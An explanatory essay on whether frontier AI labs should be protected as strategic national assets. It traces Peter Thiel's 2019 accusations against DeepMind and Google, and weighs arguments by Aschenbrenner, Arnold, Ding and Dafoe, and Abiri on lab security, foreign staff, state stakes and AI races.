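# AI research labs as strategic national assets, and the security risks of cross-border collaboration

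## What the question means and how it arose

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Few firms do this, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) places them in two countries, in practice the United States and China. Governments have begun to treat these labs as strategic national assets, meaning things a state protects or controls because losing them would weaken its power. The term is political and has no single legal meaning. People disagree about whether AI labs need such protection, and whether it should include keeping foreigners off their staff and away from their models. The argument became public in July 2019, when the American investor Peter Thiel asked whether foreign intelligence services had infiltrated DeepMind, a London AI lab owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

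### The dispute of 2019

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010. They wanted to build AI general enough to be useful for almost any task, and they began by teaching programs to play old Atari video games. Peter Thiel and Elon Musk were early investors. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million, and people still argue about whether Britain should have allowed the sale. DeepMind became famous in March 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a champion Go player, four games to one. In 2019 the lab had a British headquarters, an American owner and a reputation that rested largely on games. Google merged it with another of its AI groups in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, which now makes the Gemini models.

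Complaints about Google's work in China began before Thiel's speech. At a Senate hearing on 14 March 2019, Senator Josh Hawley asked defence officials about that work. General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed that it indirectly benefited the Chinese military, then called it "more of a direct benefit". He gave no example in the transcript published by Hawley's office, *In Exchange with Hawley, Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing “Direct Benefit”* (2019). Dunford met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 27 March. President Trump also spoke to Pichai and afterwards tweeted that Pichai was "totally committed to the U.S. Military", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*.

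Thiel reopened the matter on Sunday 14 July, in the opening speech of the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. He argued that the kind of AI DeepMind develops is a potential "military weapon", and that Silicon Valley had been "a lot more dishonest" about this than the nuclear physicists of the 1940s, as a Bloomberg report relates in South China Morning Post's *Billionaire investor Peter Thiel takes aim at Google*. He then put three questions to Google. Fox Business' *Google denies Peter Thiel's allegation of 'treasonous' links to China* gives their wording, which it took from the news site Axios. In substance they were:

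1. How many foreign intelligence agencies have "infiltrated your Manhattan Project for AI"?
2. Do Google's senior managers believe that Chinese intelligence has thoroughly infiltrated them?
3. Does that belief explain their "seemingly treasonous decision" to work with the Chinese military and not the American one, on the reasoning that spies will carry out of the back door whatever does not leave by the front?

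The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The complaint about the American military referred to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google had decided in 2018 not to renew it. Thiel wanted the FBI and the CIA to ask the questions, in what he called "a not excessively gentle manner".

Google dismissed the allegations as baseless, telling the news agency AFP, "We do not work with the Chinese military" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019). It also questioned the motives of Thiel, who supported Trump and sat on the board of Facebook, a competitor of Google. On 16 July Trump tweeted that his administration would "take a look".

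The administration's look into Google was brief. On 24 July Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin told the broadcaster CNBC that he and the president "did diligence on this issue" and knew of no Google work with the Chinese government that raised concerns. *US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin seemingly defuses Donald Trump’s ‘treason’ probe threat* (Hendel, 2019) reports that Mnuchin and Trump met Pichai that week and came away assured that Google did "very minimal" work in China, all of it open source. A fuller quotation in Law&Crime begins "They assured us". Mnuchin described no other inquiry, so by his public account the finding was based on what Google had told him.

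Mnuchin's finding also covered only part of the charge. The Treasury's interest came from Google's plan for an AI centre in Beijing and its help with censored search, according to Government Executive's *When Trump Threatens Google, Here’s What He Doesn’t Get* (2019). Mnuchin's statement did not address whether spies had infiltrated DeepMind, and when CNBC asked him whether Thiel's comments were misguided, he did not answer directly. Two days later Trump tweeted that there "may or may not be National Security concerns" about Google and China, which The Hill's *Trump hints at investigating Google’s China work over ‘national security concerns’* (2019) read as contradicting his Treasury secretary.

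Thiel set out his case at length in *Good for Google, Bad for America*, published in the New York Times on 1 August (Thiel, 2019). He wrote that Hassabis had described DeepMind in 2010 as a Manhattan Project for AI. Thiel had taken the phrase for "figurative grandiosity", but now thought that foreign governments had taken it literally. He predicted that generals would be the first users of machine-learning tools, and therefore found it "shocking" that Google had opened an AI lab in Beijing while ending its work on Maven. The article is milder than the speech, a difference that later retellings tend to lose. It omits the infiltration charge and the word "treasonous", and calls "naïve" the most charitable word for Google's decisions.

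### Three separate claims

Thiel's accusation combined three claims, about what AI is, who had got into the lab, and where research done in China ends up. Each could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

*AI is military technology.* Thiel granted that AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, but he stressed the military side, arguing that computer vision and data analysis help any army gather intelligence or break into an enemy's networks. That is hard to dispute, but it is not specific to DeepMind. Thiel wrote that the lab was "not clearly any closer" to its goal of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that rivals human ability across the board, and he located the military value in tasks he called "relatively mundane". By that reasoning, a firm that sorts photographs also makes military technology. Showing that one particular lab deserves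 protection would require evidence that its models do something militarily useful that an army could not get elsewhere.

Thiel suggested, in the form of a question, that spies were inside the lab, and he offered no evidence for it. The technology writer John Gruber (2019), who posted Thiel's three questions the next day, wrote that he did not know whether there was any merit to them. AFP called the allegation that Google worked with China's government or military "unsubstantiated". Nobody refuted the infiltration charge either. Google denied working with the Chinese military, but that does not rule out spies among its employees, and the company might not know about them. Making progress on this factual question requires court records and disclosed incidents.

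Thiel had more support for his claim that research done in China reaches China's army. Besides Dunford, he could quote Ash Carter, President Obama's last defence secretary, who had said that anyone working in China cannot know whether a project is for the military. Thiel's own premise was that the Communist Party had written "civil-military fusion" into its constitution in 2017, and that this "mandates" sharing all research in China with the People's Liberation Army. Fox Business, in *Peter Thiel: Google is sharing the 'crown jewel' of its AI efforts with China*, reported that China had passed a law to that effect, but Thiel had cited only the party's constitution. Neither Thiel nor Dunford named a piece of Google research that the Chinese army had used. AFP mentioned one report, from earlier in 2019, of a Google scientist who took part in a project with possible military applications.

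In much of the dispute over China, the two sides were making different claims. Google said it did not work with the Chinese military, and Dunford said the Chinese military benefited from Google's work. Both can be true, since an army can use research that nobody did on its behalf. Mnuchin's reassurance has a similar gap. An open-source project in Beijing gives away no secrets, because anyone may download and adapt the software, but that includes the People's Liberation Army, which can also download the open-source work Google does in California. If open research is the worry, closing the Beijing office would do little, and the remedy would have to be less publishing everywhere.

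Thiel's Times article also never connected DeepMind to Beijing. He called DeepMind the "crown jewel" of Google's AI effort and then described an AI lab that Google, DeepMind's sister company under Alphabet, had opened in China. He gave no example of work passing between DeepMind and that lab.

### What a lab has to lose

Thiel's distinction between the front door and the back door raises the question of what would leave the lab. In 2019 DeepMind routinely sent much of its work out the front door by publishing it, and by 2020 it had published more than a thousand papers. Frontier labs today publish less of their commercially important work, and a rival state might want four kinds of thing from them.

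A lab's most compact asset is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The files are large but portable. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. Stored at one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Nobody needs to steal Kimi K3, because it is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

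Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models. People can carry them in documents or in memory, which makes them harder to guard than a file on a server. They may also be worth more in the long run than a model's weights, since a thief with only the weights has the current model but not the methods for building the next one. The labs either take this risk seriously or see some advantage in raising it. *AI Behind Closed Doors (2025)*, a primer on how companies use their own models internally, describes partnerships that AI companies have proposed to the US government. Their aims include protecting algorithmic secrets from foreign industrial espionage and speeding up security clearances for AI professionals.

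Some of a lab's staff may be insider threats, meaning that they could use their legitimate access to steal, leak or sabotage its work. Far more often, a researcher takes a job elsewhere and brings along what she knows. That is a loss to the lab and perhaps to the country, but it is usually not a crime. Restricting foreign researchers is an odd way to prevent this loss, because a lab that turns them away goes without their knowledge from the start.

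Finally, computing power means the specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China account for about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. A rival can't copy a data centre as it could a file, but it can rent time on one, buy or smuggle chips, or try to sabotage the building. The need for computing power also limits the harm from other losses, since stolen weights are of little use without the chips to run them.

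Outsiders can copy some of a model's ability without access to its weights by training another model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. An ordinary customer account may be enough to collect the outputs, and security guards and staff background checks do not prevent collection through such an account.

States try to prevent several of these losses with export controls, laws that require a government licence before listed goods, software or knowledge go abroad or to foreigners. US export law depends on whether the recipient is a foreign person, which means any foreign organisation and, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is called a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. For example, letting a French engineer read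 controlled technical files in San Francisco counts as an export to France.

### A ladder of treatments

Calling a lab a strategic national asset leaves open what the state should do about it. The options range from a briefing by a security agency to outright government ownership, and each depends on a different assumption.

| Treatment | What the state does | What has to be true for it to help |
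|---|---|---|
| Security advice | Warns labs about threats and tests models with the lab's consent | The state knows things that the labs do not |
| Mandatory security standards | Orders labs to reach a set level of protection and checks that they do | Theft is a real danger and labs underspend on preventing it |
| Limits on foreign staff and users | Demands a licence or vetting before foreigners build or use a model | Nationality predicts risk well enough to justify losing people and customers |
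| Investment screening | Reviews purchases of domestic firms, or stakes in them, on security grounds, and can block them | A foreign owner could move the technology or redirect the lab |
| State stake | Takes shares in the lab | Shares bring the state something that laws and contracts cannot |
| State ownership | Takes over the lab | Private owners would fail to protect it even under binding rules |

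Evidence for one step need not support the next. If an engineer copies confidential files and flies abroad with them, that is a good reason to tighten controls on who can copy what, and it may be a reason to vet staff, but it has no bearing on who should own the company. If an army comes to depend on a lab's models, it has grounds for wanting a guaranteed supply, but its dependence is not evidence that the lab's foreign researchers are a danger.

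Writers on nationalisation also describe controls short of seizure. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls formal seizure "only the outer edge of a broader continuum" and expects Washington to begin with reporting and model tests, then require permission for certain deployments, and then draw the labs into classified work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project (2025)* observes that a government could gather all development of the most advanced AI into one project under its direct control without literally nationalising a company, and get much the same result.

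A government need not climb the ladder in order. In June 2026 the United States used two quite different rungs. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) describes an order, signed by President Trump on 2 June, that asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. The order calls this a "voluntary framework", and it belongs near the bottom of the ladder. Later in June the Department of Commerce told the AI company Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched both models off for everybody.

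Mandatory standards seem to offer a middle course, but a government could not impose the strictest ones immediately. The research institute RAND grades the protection of model weights on a scale from SL1, meant to stop amateurs, to SL5, meant to stop the most capable states. *AI Security Priorities (2026)*, a research agenda on lab security, estimates that private money could bring a lab to SL3 in about a year and to SL4 in two or three. SL5 would take at least five years and need active help from national security agencies, so no lab could comply with a law that required it next year.

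Investment screening deals with the loss of a company through an ordinary sale rather than theft. DeepMind shows why it matters which country's asset a lab is considered to be. Thiel called for American agencies to question the lab, which had its headquarters in London, and the request made sense because an American company had bought it five years before. If the British government had wanted to keep DeepMind as a British asset, it would have had to act at the time of the sale in 2014.

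Proposals for the US government to take stakes in AI companies have so far had little to do with espionage. In June 2026 US officials were weighing a plan under which AI companies would give the government equity, and the returns might fund a dividend to American households, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a stake of 50 per cent that same week. By July, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was suggesting 5 per cent for all the leading companies, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. Trump has since said "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and has pointed to the government's deal with the chipmaker Intel as a model, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes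 in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In that deal the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of the shares and got no seat on the board. A similar stake in an AI lab would give the Treasury an income but would not change the lab's security.

Others advocate full state ownership for different reasons. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction, as Thiel might have done, but objects to the "oligarchs" who control it at home. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Altman as saying that it "might be better" if building artificial general intelligence were a government project, though he added that this did not seem very likely on the current path. The practical objection is that a takeover could destroy what it was meant to secure. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalised lab in China,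 where the government has far more power to compel companies than Washington has, could fall behind if it lost its best researchers, even with privileged access to the state's computing power.

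## The arguments that AI research is military technology

Thiel's argument about China has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI helps any army that uses it.
2. Research done in a rival state reaches that state's army.
3. A company that shares AI research with a rival state therefore arms it.

Both premises are partly true, but they aren't enough to support the conclusion. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Jason Ross Arnold later built stronger cases by adding claims about how powerful AI will become and how badly the labs guard it.

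### What makes a technology strategic

Few people would deny that AI helps armies. So do diesel and boots, and no government treats every boot factory as a national asset. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a stricter test than usefulness in war. They write it as a rough formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or harm that falls on someone other than the firm or military branch making the decision, so the decision-maker gives it too little weight. Nationalisation is the degree to which those side effects help one country against its rivals instead of spreading to everyone, and does not refer here to state ownership. The three terms are multiplied together, so a very low score on any one makes the product low. Machine guns matter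 to every army, but existing suppliers provide them without help from the top of government, so they are not strategic by this test.

Thiel's first premise shows only that AI is important, not that it is strategic. American officials confused the two in the late 1980s, when they worried about losing ground to Japan. One measure of high-tech trade counted whole industries, including products such as scales and cash registers. When analysts counted only high-tech products, a deficit of $17 billion for 1985 to 1988 became a surplus of $3.5 billion. Meanwhile, military planners had overlooked Avtex, the only producer of a rayon fibre used in missiles and rockets, until it announced in November 1988 that it was closing. The government and the aerospace industry then had to negotiate a deal to keep it open. Ding and Dafoe don't claim that better labels would have changed the outcome of the rivalry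 with Japan, and their formula provides no way to measure its terms. It is still a useful check on the assumption that the state must guard a technology because armies want it.

### Research done in China

Thiel's second premise has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that researchers in China must share all their work with the army. Thiel based this claim on the Communist Party's constitution, which cannot establish it, because a party constitution sets out the party's aims and binds its members. A company's or university's duty to hand over its results would have to come from a statute, a contract or an official's order. Thiel also offered no evidence of what happens in practice, for example how often the army asks for civilian AI research and how it uses what it receives.

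The weak version of the argument is Ash Carter's remark that anyone working in China cannot know whether a project is for the military. It does not depend on a mandate, and it is more plausible than the strong version. Armies everywhere rely on civilian industry for technologies with many uses, and a state that has made this an official goal will presumably try harder than most. A government may reasonably restrict some kinds of work because they might help a hostile army. But this version supports only the claim that the work may help the rival somewhat, rather than that it arms the rival, which leaves open how much it helps.

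It is hard to estimate how much Google's Beijing lab helped China's military. Fei-Fei Li, the executive who opened it, described its work as "basic A.I. research", and if Google published the results, the lab's location made little difference to who could read them. The lab may still have helped by training local researchers who later worked on military projects, though Thiel did not make that point.

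His conclusion therefore depends on the missing premise that sharing gives the rival something it would not otherwise have. Ding and Dafoe consider knowledge less strategic if it spreads freely to rivals, however valuable it is, and give basic medical research as an example. Anyone who calls an AI lab a strategic asset has to show that it holds something that does not spread by itself.

### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

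In a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI research is military technology. He expected artificial general intelligence by about 2027 and, soon afterwards, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts. Once a model can do the work of an AI researcher, he argued, a lab can run huge numbers of copies to build better models, which then speed up the research further. He called this an intelligence explosion. The first country to reach this point could then use the same automated researchers to develop weapons.

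In his essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show the value of a technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which roughly matched or outnumbered the American-led coalition in troops and tanks. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, and he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great an advantage.

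That comparison depends on how much AI speeds up military progress. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so each year of lead would be worth ten or more ordinary years, and two or three years would match the gap in the Gulf War. If AI only doubled the pace of progress, a two-year lead would be worth four ordinary years, and a four-year lead would not have routed Iraq so easily. The Gulf War is decent evidence that a very long lead can decide a war, but not evidence of how fast AI will move, which is the weakest part of the argument. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the 2027 date rested on assumptions that needed further scrutiny.

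Aschenbrenner thinks China can compete by building more data centres than the United States and stealing the methods for using them. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he therefore calls for protecting model weights and algorithmic secrets. He concedes that stealing the weights of GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, would not help China much. But he expects weights to matter once a model can automate research, and the defences take years to build. He argues that algorithmic secrets need protection now because labs are already developing the methods for that model. He estimates that keeping these secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He thinks labs can keep them because perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need the full details of a given breakthrough.

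His remedy resembles a weapons programme. Data centres would be cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would undergo extreme vetting, work under constant monitoring in rooms built for classified material, and have less freedom to leave. He doubts that a private company could manage this alone.

Thiel had argued that ordinary AI tools already had military value, while Aschenbrenner's argument rests on a machine nobody had built. His case can therefore be right even if today's models are of modest use to soldiers, and tests of those models, such as hacking tests, can only partly confirm it. He did make one dated forecast, that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders can't easily check the prediction because a successful theft may stay hidden. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later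 review of his forecasts on a personal website, Dubach finds the ones about computing and energy more convincing than the ones about politics. Aschenbrenner had expected governments to tighten security as AI improved, and Dubach points to commercial deals and looser export controls as signs of the opposite.

The effect of this security on the pace of research is also disputed. To those who complain that it would slow research, Aschenbrenner answers that it is better to build a lead at 90 per cent of full speed and keep it than to build one at full speed and have it all stolen. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the labs are far from being able to resist a state, but expects the security needed to do so to slow research "a lot", including safety research.

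His comparison also assumes that a lab loses all its secrets without strong security and none with it. If a lab's edge is the progress it makes multiplied by the share it keeps secret, his figures give 1 × 0 = 0 without strong security and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 with it. In a hypothetical case, a lab with ordinary security leaks half of its methods, for an edge of 0.5. If strict security slows its work by 20 per cent and cuts the leak only to 40 per cent, its edge falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the same measures cut the leak to 10 per cent, its edge rises to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Whether strict security is worthwhile therefore depends on how much leakage it stops, and Aschenbrenner offers no measurement of that.

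### Arnold's case for treating labs as strategic sites

A year later, Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has also written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, made a more moderate case in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025). He was responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had proposed a law requiring labs to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold supported disclosure but thought it could not stop a foreign intelligence service. He argued that labs working towards artificial general intelligence resemble private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories more than drug companies, and that the state should treat them as "strategic national assets".

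His proposal has three tiers. Low-risk models would stay unregulated apart from minimal disclosure. Developers of intermediate models would have to disclose more and run safety evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy for sensitive items such as weights and new algorithms. For high-risk models, he wants data centres that the government audits, a new classification system for the models and the methods of building them, and federal clearance for staff. A task force of lab executives, independent scientists and security officials would set the boundaries between tiers, using signs such as a model's ability to plan strategically or act on its own.

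Arnold's tiers address the main weakness in Thiel's first premise, because a program that sorts photographs would fall in the lowest tier no matter how many armies used it. Arnold also says that a full Manhattan Project may not be necessary. The United States gives security clearances almost exclusively to its own citizens, so his top tier could in effect exclude foreigners, even though he does not propose to. A French or Indian researcher at an American lab could lose access to the most advanced work even if no one had judged her a risk.

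His evidence for the threat is stronger than his evidence for what a thief would gain. He cites the FBI's statement that it opens a new China-related counterintelligence case every 12 hours, a figure that covers the whole economy. His account of the labs' weaknesses relies on *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, former state hackers and researchers at leading labs. These specialists know a good deal about methods of attack, but their testimony is weaker evidence of what attackers have already taken.

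Some of the language in this debate has also become more certain with repetition. Arnold states that the leading labs "are the security equivalent of swiss cheese". The same comparison appears in a passage by the investor Marc Andreessen that Aschenbrenner had quoted in 2024. Andreessen added that China was getting nightly downloads of all American AI research, which he introduced as "My own assumption".

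### The comparison with nuclear weapons

All three writers compare AI to nuclear technology. The comparison best supports their case for secrecy, which Aschenbrenner illustrates with a story from 1940. Enrico Fermi, working in the United States, had measured how graphite absorbs neutrons, and his results suggested that it could be used in a reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard begged him not to publish. Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe made a similar measurement and wrongly concluded that graphite would not work. With no published result to check his against, the Germans turned to heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner believes doomed their project.

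The story shows that withholding one number can matter a great deal. But the secrecy worked because the Germans made a mistake, which a second careful measurement in Germany would have corrected. Secrecy of this kind can't be relied on against a rival with many competent teams. The story also counts against closing labs to foreigners. A rule based on nationality would have excluded both Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, and Fermi, a citizen of Italy, which had just entered the war on Germany's side.

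The usual objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons is that software can be copied. Somebody who steals a bomb design still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes years and large factories to produce, whereas stolen model weights are already the finished product and can be copied at no cost. American controls on encryption software in the 1990s ran into the same difficulty. Inspectors can monitor uranium under a treaty, but they have nothing comparable to monitor when the technology is a file.

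Aschenbrenner accepts the difference but draws the opposite lesson. He argues that if the weights are the weapon itself, guarding them matters more than guarding a blueprint did, and he asks the reader to imagine the Nazis receiving an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. This is a fair argument for the value of secrecy, but it does not show that secrecy is feasible. Weights are easy to copy, which makes a theft so damaging but also makes it hard to prevent and impossible to reverse.

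The comparison partly holds for advanced chips, which are scarce and very hard to make. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, model a country's AI power as a product of chips, electricity, cooling water, data and skilled staff. A shortage of any one can halt growth. For example, a country may have the chips but lack the electricity to run them. They prefer to compare AI with air power, which requires a country to be able to design and build aircraft and to keep them on airfields that an enemy can find. Data centres are as easy to find, and the paper mentions that Iran has targeted some with drones. The model is a diagram of causes without measurements, so it can show where limits may arise but not which one a given country will hit first.

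If chips are as essential to AI as uranium is to nuclear weapons, a country that steals AI research but lacks chips gains much less, which weakens the case for extreme secrecy. Aschenbrenner answers first that China can make do with its own chips. He put a Huawei chip of the time at only two to three times worse value for money than an equivalent from the American firm Nvidia, although he admitted that nobody knew how many China could produce. His second and better answer is that algorithmic secrets let a country do more with whatever chips it has. If export controls triple a Chinese lab's computing costs, but leaked methods let it train the same model with a third of the computing, the leak cancels the effect of the controls. On this view, a government that spends heavily on guarding either chips or secrets while neglecting the other wastes its effort.

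Open-weight models limit the value of a lab's secrets, because a rival doesn't need to steal what it can download. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that these models have caught up with the commercial frontier for most purposes, and that a government wanting control should prefer them because no supplier can withdraw a model whose weights the government already holds. The paper is a polemic, and it relies on a reported training cost of under $6 million for a model by the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which leaves out much of the cost of development. But it makes a reasonable, more modest claim that the secret worth protecting is now the gap between a lab's best model and the best free one, rather than everything the lab can do.

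### AI as the new electricity

Another objection is that although AI will change warfare, the lab is not the source of power. Economists call a technology general-purpose when it keeps improving, spreads into almost every industry and delivers its full benefits only after people redesign other things around it. Electricity is the standard example. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power from such technologies more by spreading them through the economy than by inventing them first. He explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that such a technology has potential users in nearly every sector, so a great deal depends on how many of them adopt it.

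*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) applies the idea to armies. It finds that electricity changed war through many separate uses, such as radio, searchlights, submarine motors and the aiming of naval guns, each of which took a long time to arrive. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but needed about fifteen years to adopt it fully, partly because senior officers saw that it would let people on shore give them orders. Radar, perhaps the most important military use, came half a century after the physics behind it.

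Their main comparison is between Britain and Russia. The Russian army worked hard to electrify. It paid for research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and few skilled workers, and it imported critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans could follow detailed Russian communications and marching orders, and took 100,000 prisoners. Britain, with a much stronger electrical industry, had one of the best signals systems of the war.

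Russia was generally poorer than Britain, which might explain the gap without any theory about electricity. Ding and Dafoe check this by looking at submarines, a narrow technology that didn't need a broad industry behind it. Russia nearly kept up in submarines, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, some as good as any foreign model. The control is clever, but it is one comparison between two countries, and they warn that a single case generalises poorly.

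If AI follows the same path, a spy who copied a lab's best model would bring home something useful, but his country would still need engineers and firms able to build on it. Ding and Dafoe do not conclude that the leader can relax, because they reject the view that latecomers to a general-purpose technology naturally catch up. In their theory, the strategic asset is the wider industry, which heavy secrecy could damage. Their earlier paper describes how the Pentagon promoted its own programming language, Ada, and so cut itself off from commercial software, which was improving much faster. One official later said the department would have done better to adopt almost any existing language.

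Unlike electricity, however, AI might do much of the slow work of adaptation itself. If Aschenbrenner is right about automated engineers, the lag of decades could shrink to a few years. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that autonomy distinguishes some AI systems from electricity. The two camps seem to disagree mainly about whether AI will remain a tool that people must learn to use or will replace those people. Someone who expects it to remain a tool should worry most about schools, firms and procurement, while someone who expects replacement has good reason to worry about the lab. Even with automated engineers, armies would have to build the new weapons and officers would have to accept them, and the history of naval radio suggests that acceptance can take longer than building.

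### Whether the security case feeds a race

Critics also object to the argument's effect on governments that believe it. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay posted in July 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls his narrative "performative", arguing that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes such a struggle more likely. Clancy and Naugle describe the mechanism as a feedback loop. One country starts to measure its AI against an adversary's and expands its supply of chips, power and staff. The adversary sees a threat and either does the same or tries to damage what the first country has built, which gives both countries more reason to fear each other.

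Aschenbrenner claims that secrecy makes the race safer. With a two-year lead, he writes, the United States could stop for six months at a dangerous moment to check that its systems were under control, but a two-month lead would be too short for such a pause. This serious argument explains why some people who fear AI accidents also favour locked-down labs. But it leaves out how the Chinese government would see that lead. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces, and a government that believed its opponent could gain this ability would be unlikely to wait while the opponent ran safety checks.

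In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) describes a bargain he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, in which a state drops safety rules to win the AI race and plans to fix any resulting problems afterwards. The bargain makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules slow companies enough to matter, and being first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

He disputes the first with figures from Stanford University's AI Index. On a popular ranking in which users compare chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing power and drew $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. The figures stop in early 2025, so they don't show the current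 gap, and scores on a test bunch together when every model nears the top. They do show that a lead can shrink quickly even for a country with far more money and chips.

Aschenbrenner could accept all these figures and argue that leads vanish because labs leak. Abiri lists other causes, including published models, researchers changing jobs and a steep fall in the cost of training. Guards and security clearances don't stop training from getting cheaper, and they do little to stop rivals from finding methods for themselves. Better security would probably lengthen a lead but not make it permanent.

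Abiri has good evidence that talk of a race weakens some rules. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's AI order, saying it threatened American leadership. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Its supporters warned of losing to China, and Google and OpenAI used similar language when they asked for relief from state laws. Something similar happened in China, whose 2023 rules for generative AI dropped the draft's licensing requirement but kept strict controls on content.

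But Arnold uses the same framing to ask for more regulation. He expects that lawmakers who dislike rules on business might vote for rules on national defence. The American licensing order of June 2026 suggests he had a point, since a government that favoured light regulation imposed a severe restriction overnight once it saw a security issue. The framing seems to increase support for rules that keep foreigners out, while rules that protect the public from the labs' own products tend to lose support. A law requiring secrecy could even make those public protections harder to enforce, since outside researchers can't examine a model whose methods are classified.

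### Relative and absolute gains

The choice between measuring absolute gains and relative gains underlies many of these disputes. An absolute gain is an improvement in a country's own position, whatever happens elsewhere, while a relative gain is an improvement compared with a rival. International research usually brings every country an absolute gain, but some countries always gain less than others.

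Suppose a lab at home and a lab in a rival country run a joint research programme, and the home government is considering closing it. The figures here are invented. Without the programme, the home lab would reach some goal in month 24 and the rival in month 30. With it, the home lab gets there two months sooner and the rival three months sooner.

| Invented case | Home lab arrives | Rival arrives | Home lead |
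|---|---|---|---|
| Programme continues | Month 22 | Month 27 | 5 months |
| Programme closes and the rival finds no substitute | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| Programme closes and the rival gets 2 of its 3 months elsewhere | Month 24 | Month 28 | 4 months |

If the rival has no alternative to the programme, closing it adds a month to the home lab's lead but delays the home lab's own work by two months. Aschenbrenner might accept that delay because he thinks months of lead could decide a war, while Ding might not, because in his theory it matters more how soon and how widely the whole economy can use the result.

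In the last row, the rival uses published papers, open-weight models or foreign partners to recover two of its three lost months. It then loses only one month while the home lab still loses two, so the home lead falls from five months to four. The government has slowed its own lab and shortened its lead, which is a loss by both measures.

In general, closing a collaboration changes the home country's lead by the rival's loss minus the home country's loss. With these numbers, the lead stays the same if the rival can replace exactly one of its three months, and shrinks if the rival can replace more. Thiel's argument counts what the rival receives but ignores what the rival could find elsewhere and what the home lab gets in return.

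The value of a month of progress varies, so a programme that handed over one decisive secret should be judged differently from one that produced a steady flow of ordinary papers. The partner's identity matters too. When an American lab works with researchers from Britain or Canada, those countries' progress is a loss to the United States only to the extent that it reaches a rival.

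## What military use and capability tests show

Some public evidence bears on whether AI labs hold something an army could not get elsewhere. Armies have signed contracts for the labs' models, a state-backed group has used one to break into companies, and government testers have measured how well the models hack. The contracts show that armies want the models, and the tests show what the models can do in simulations. Neither shows how much a model changes the outcome of a war, which most arguments for protecting labs depend on.

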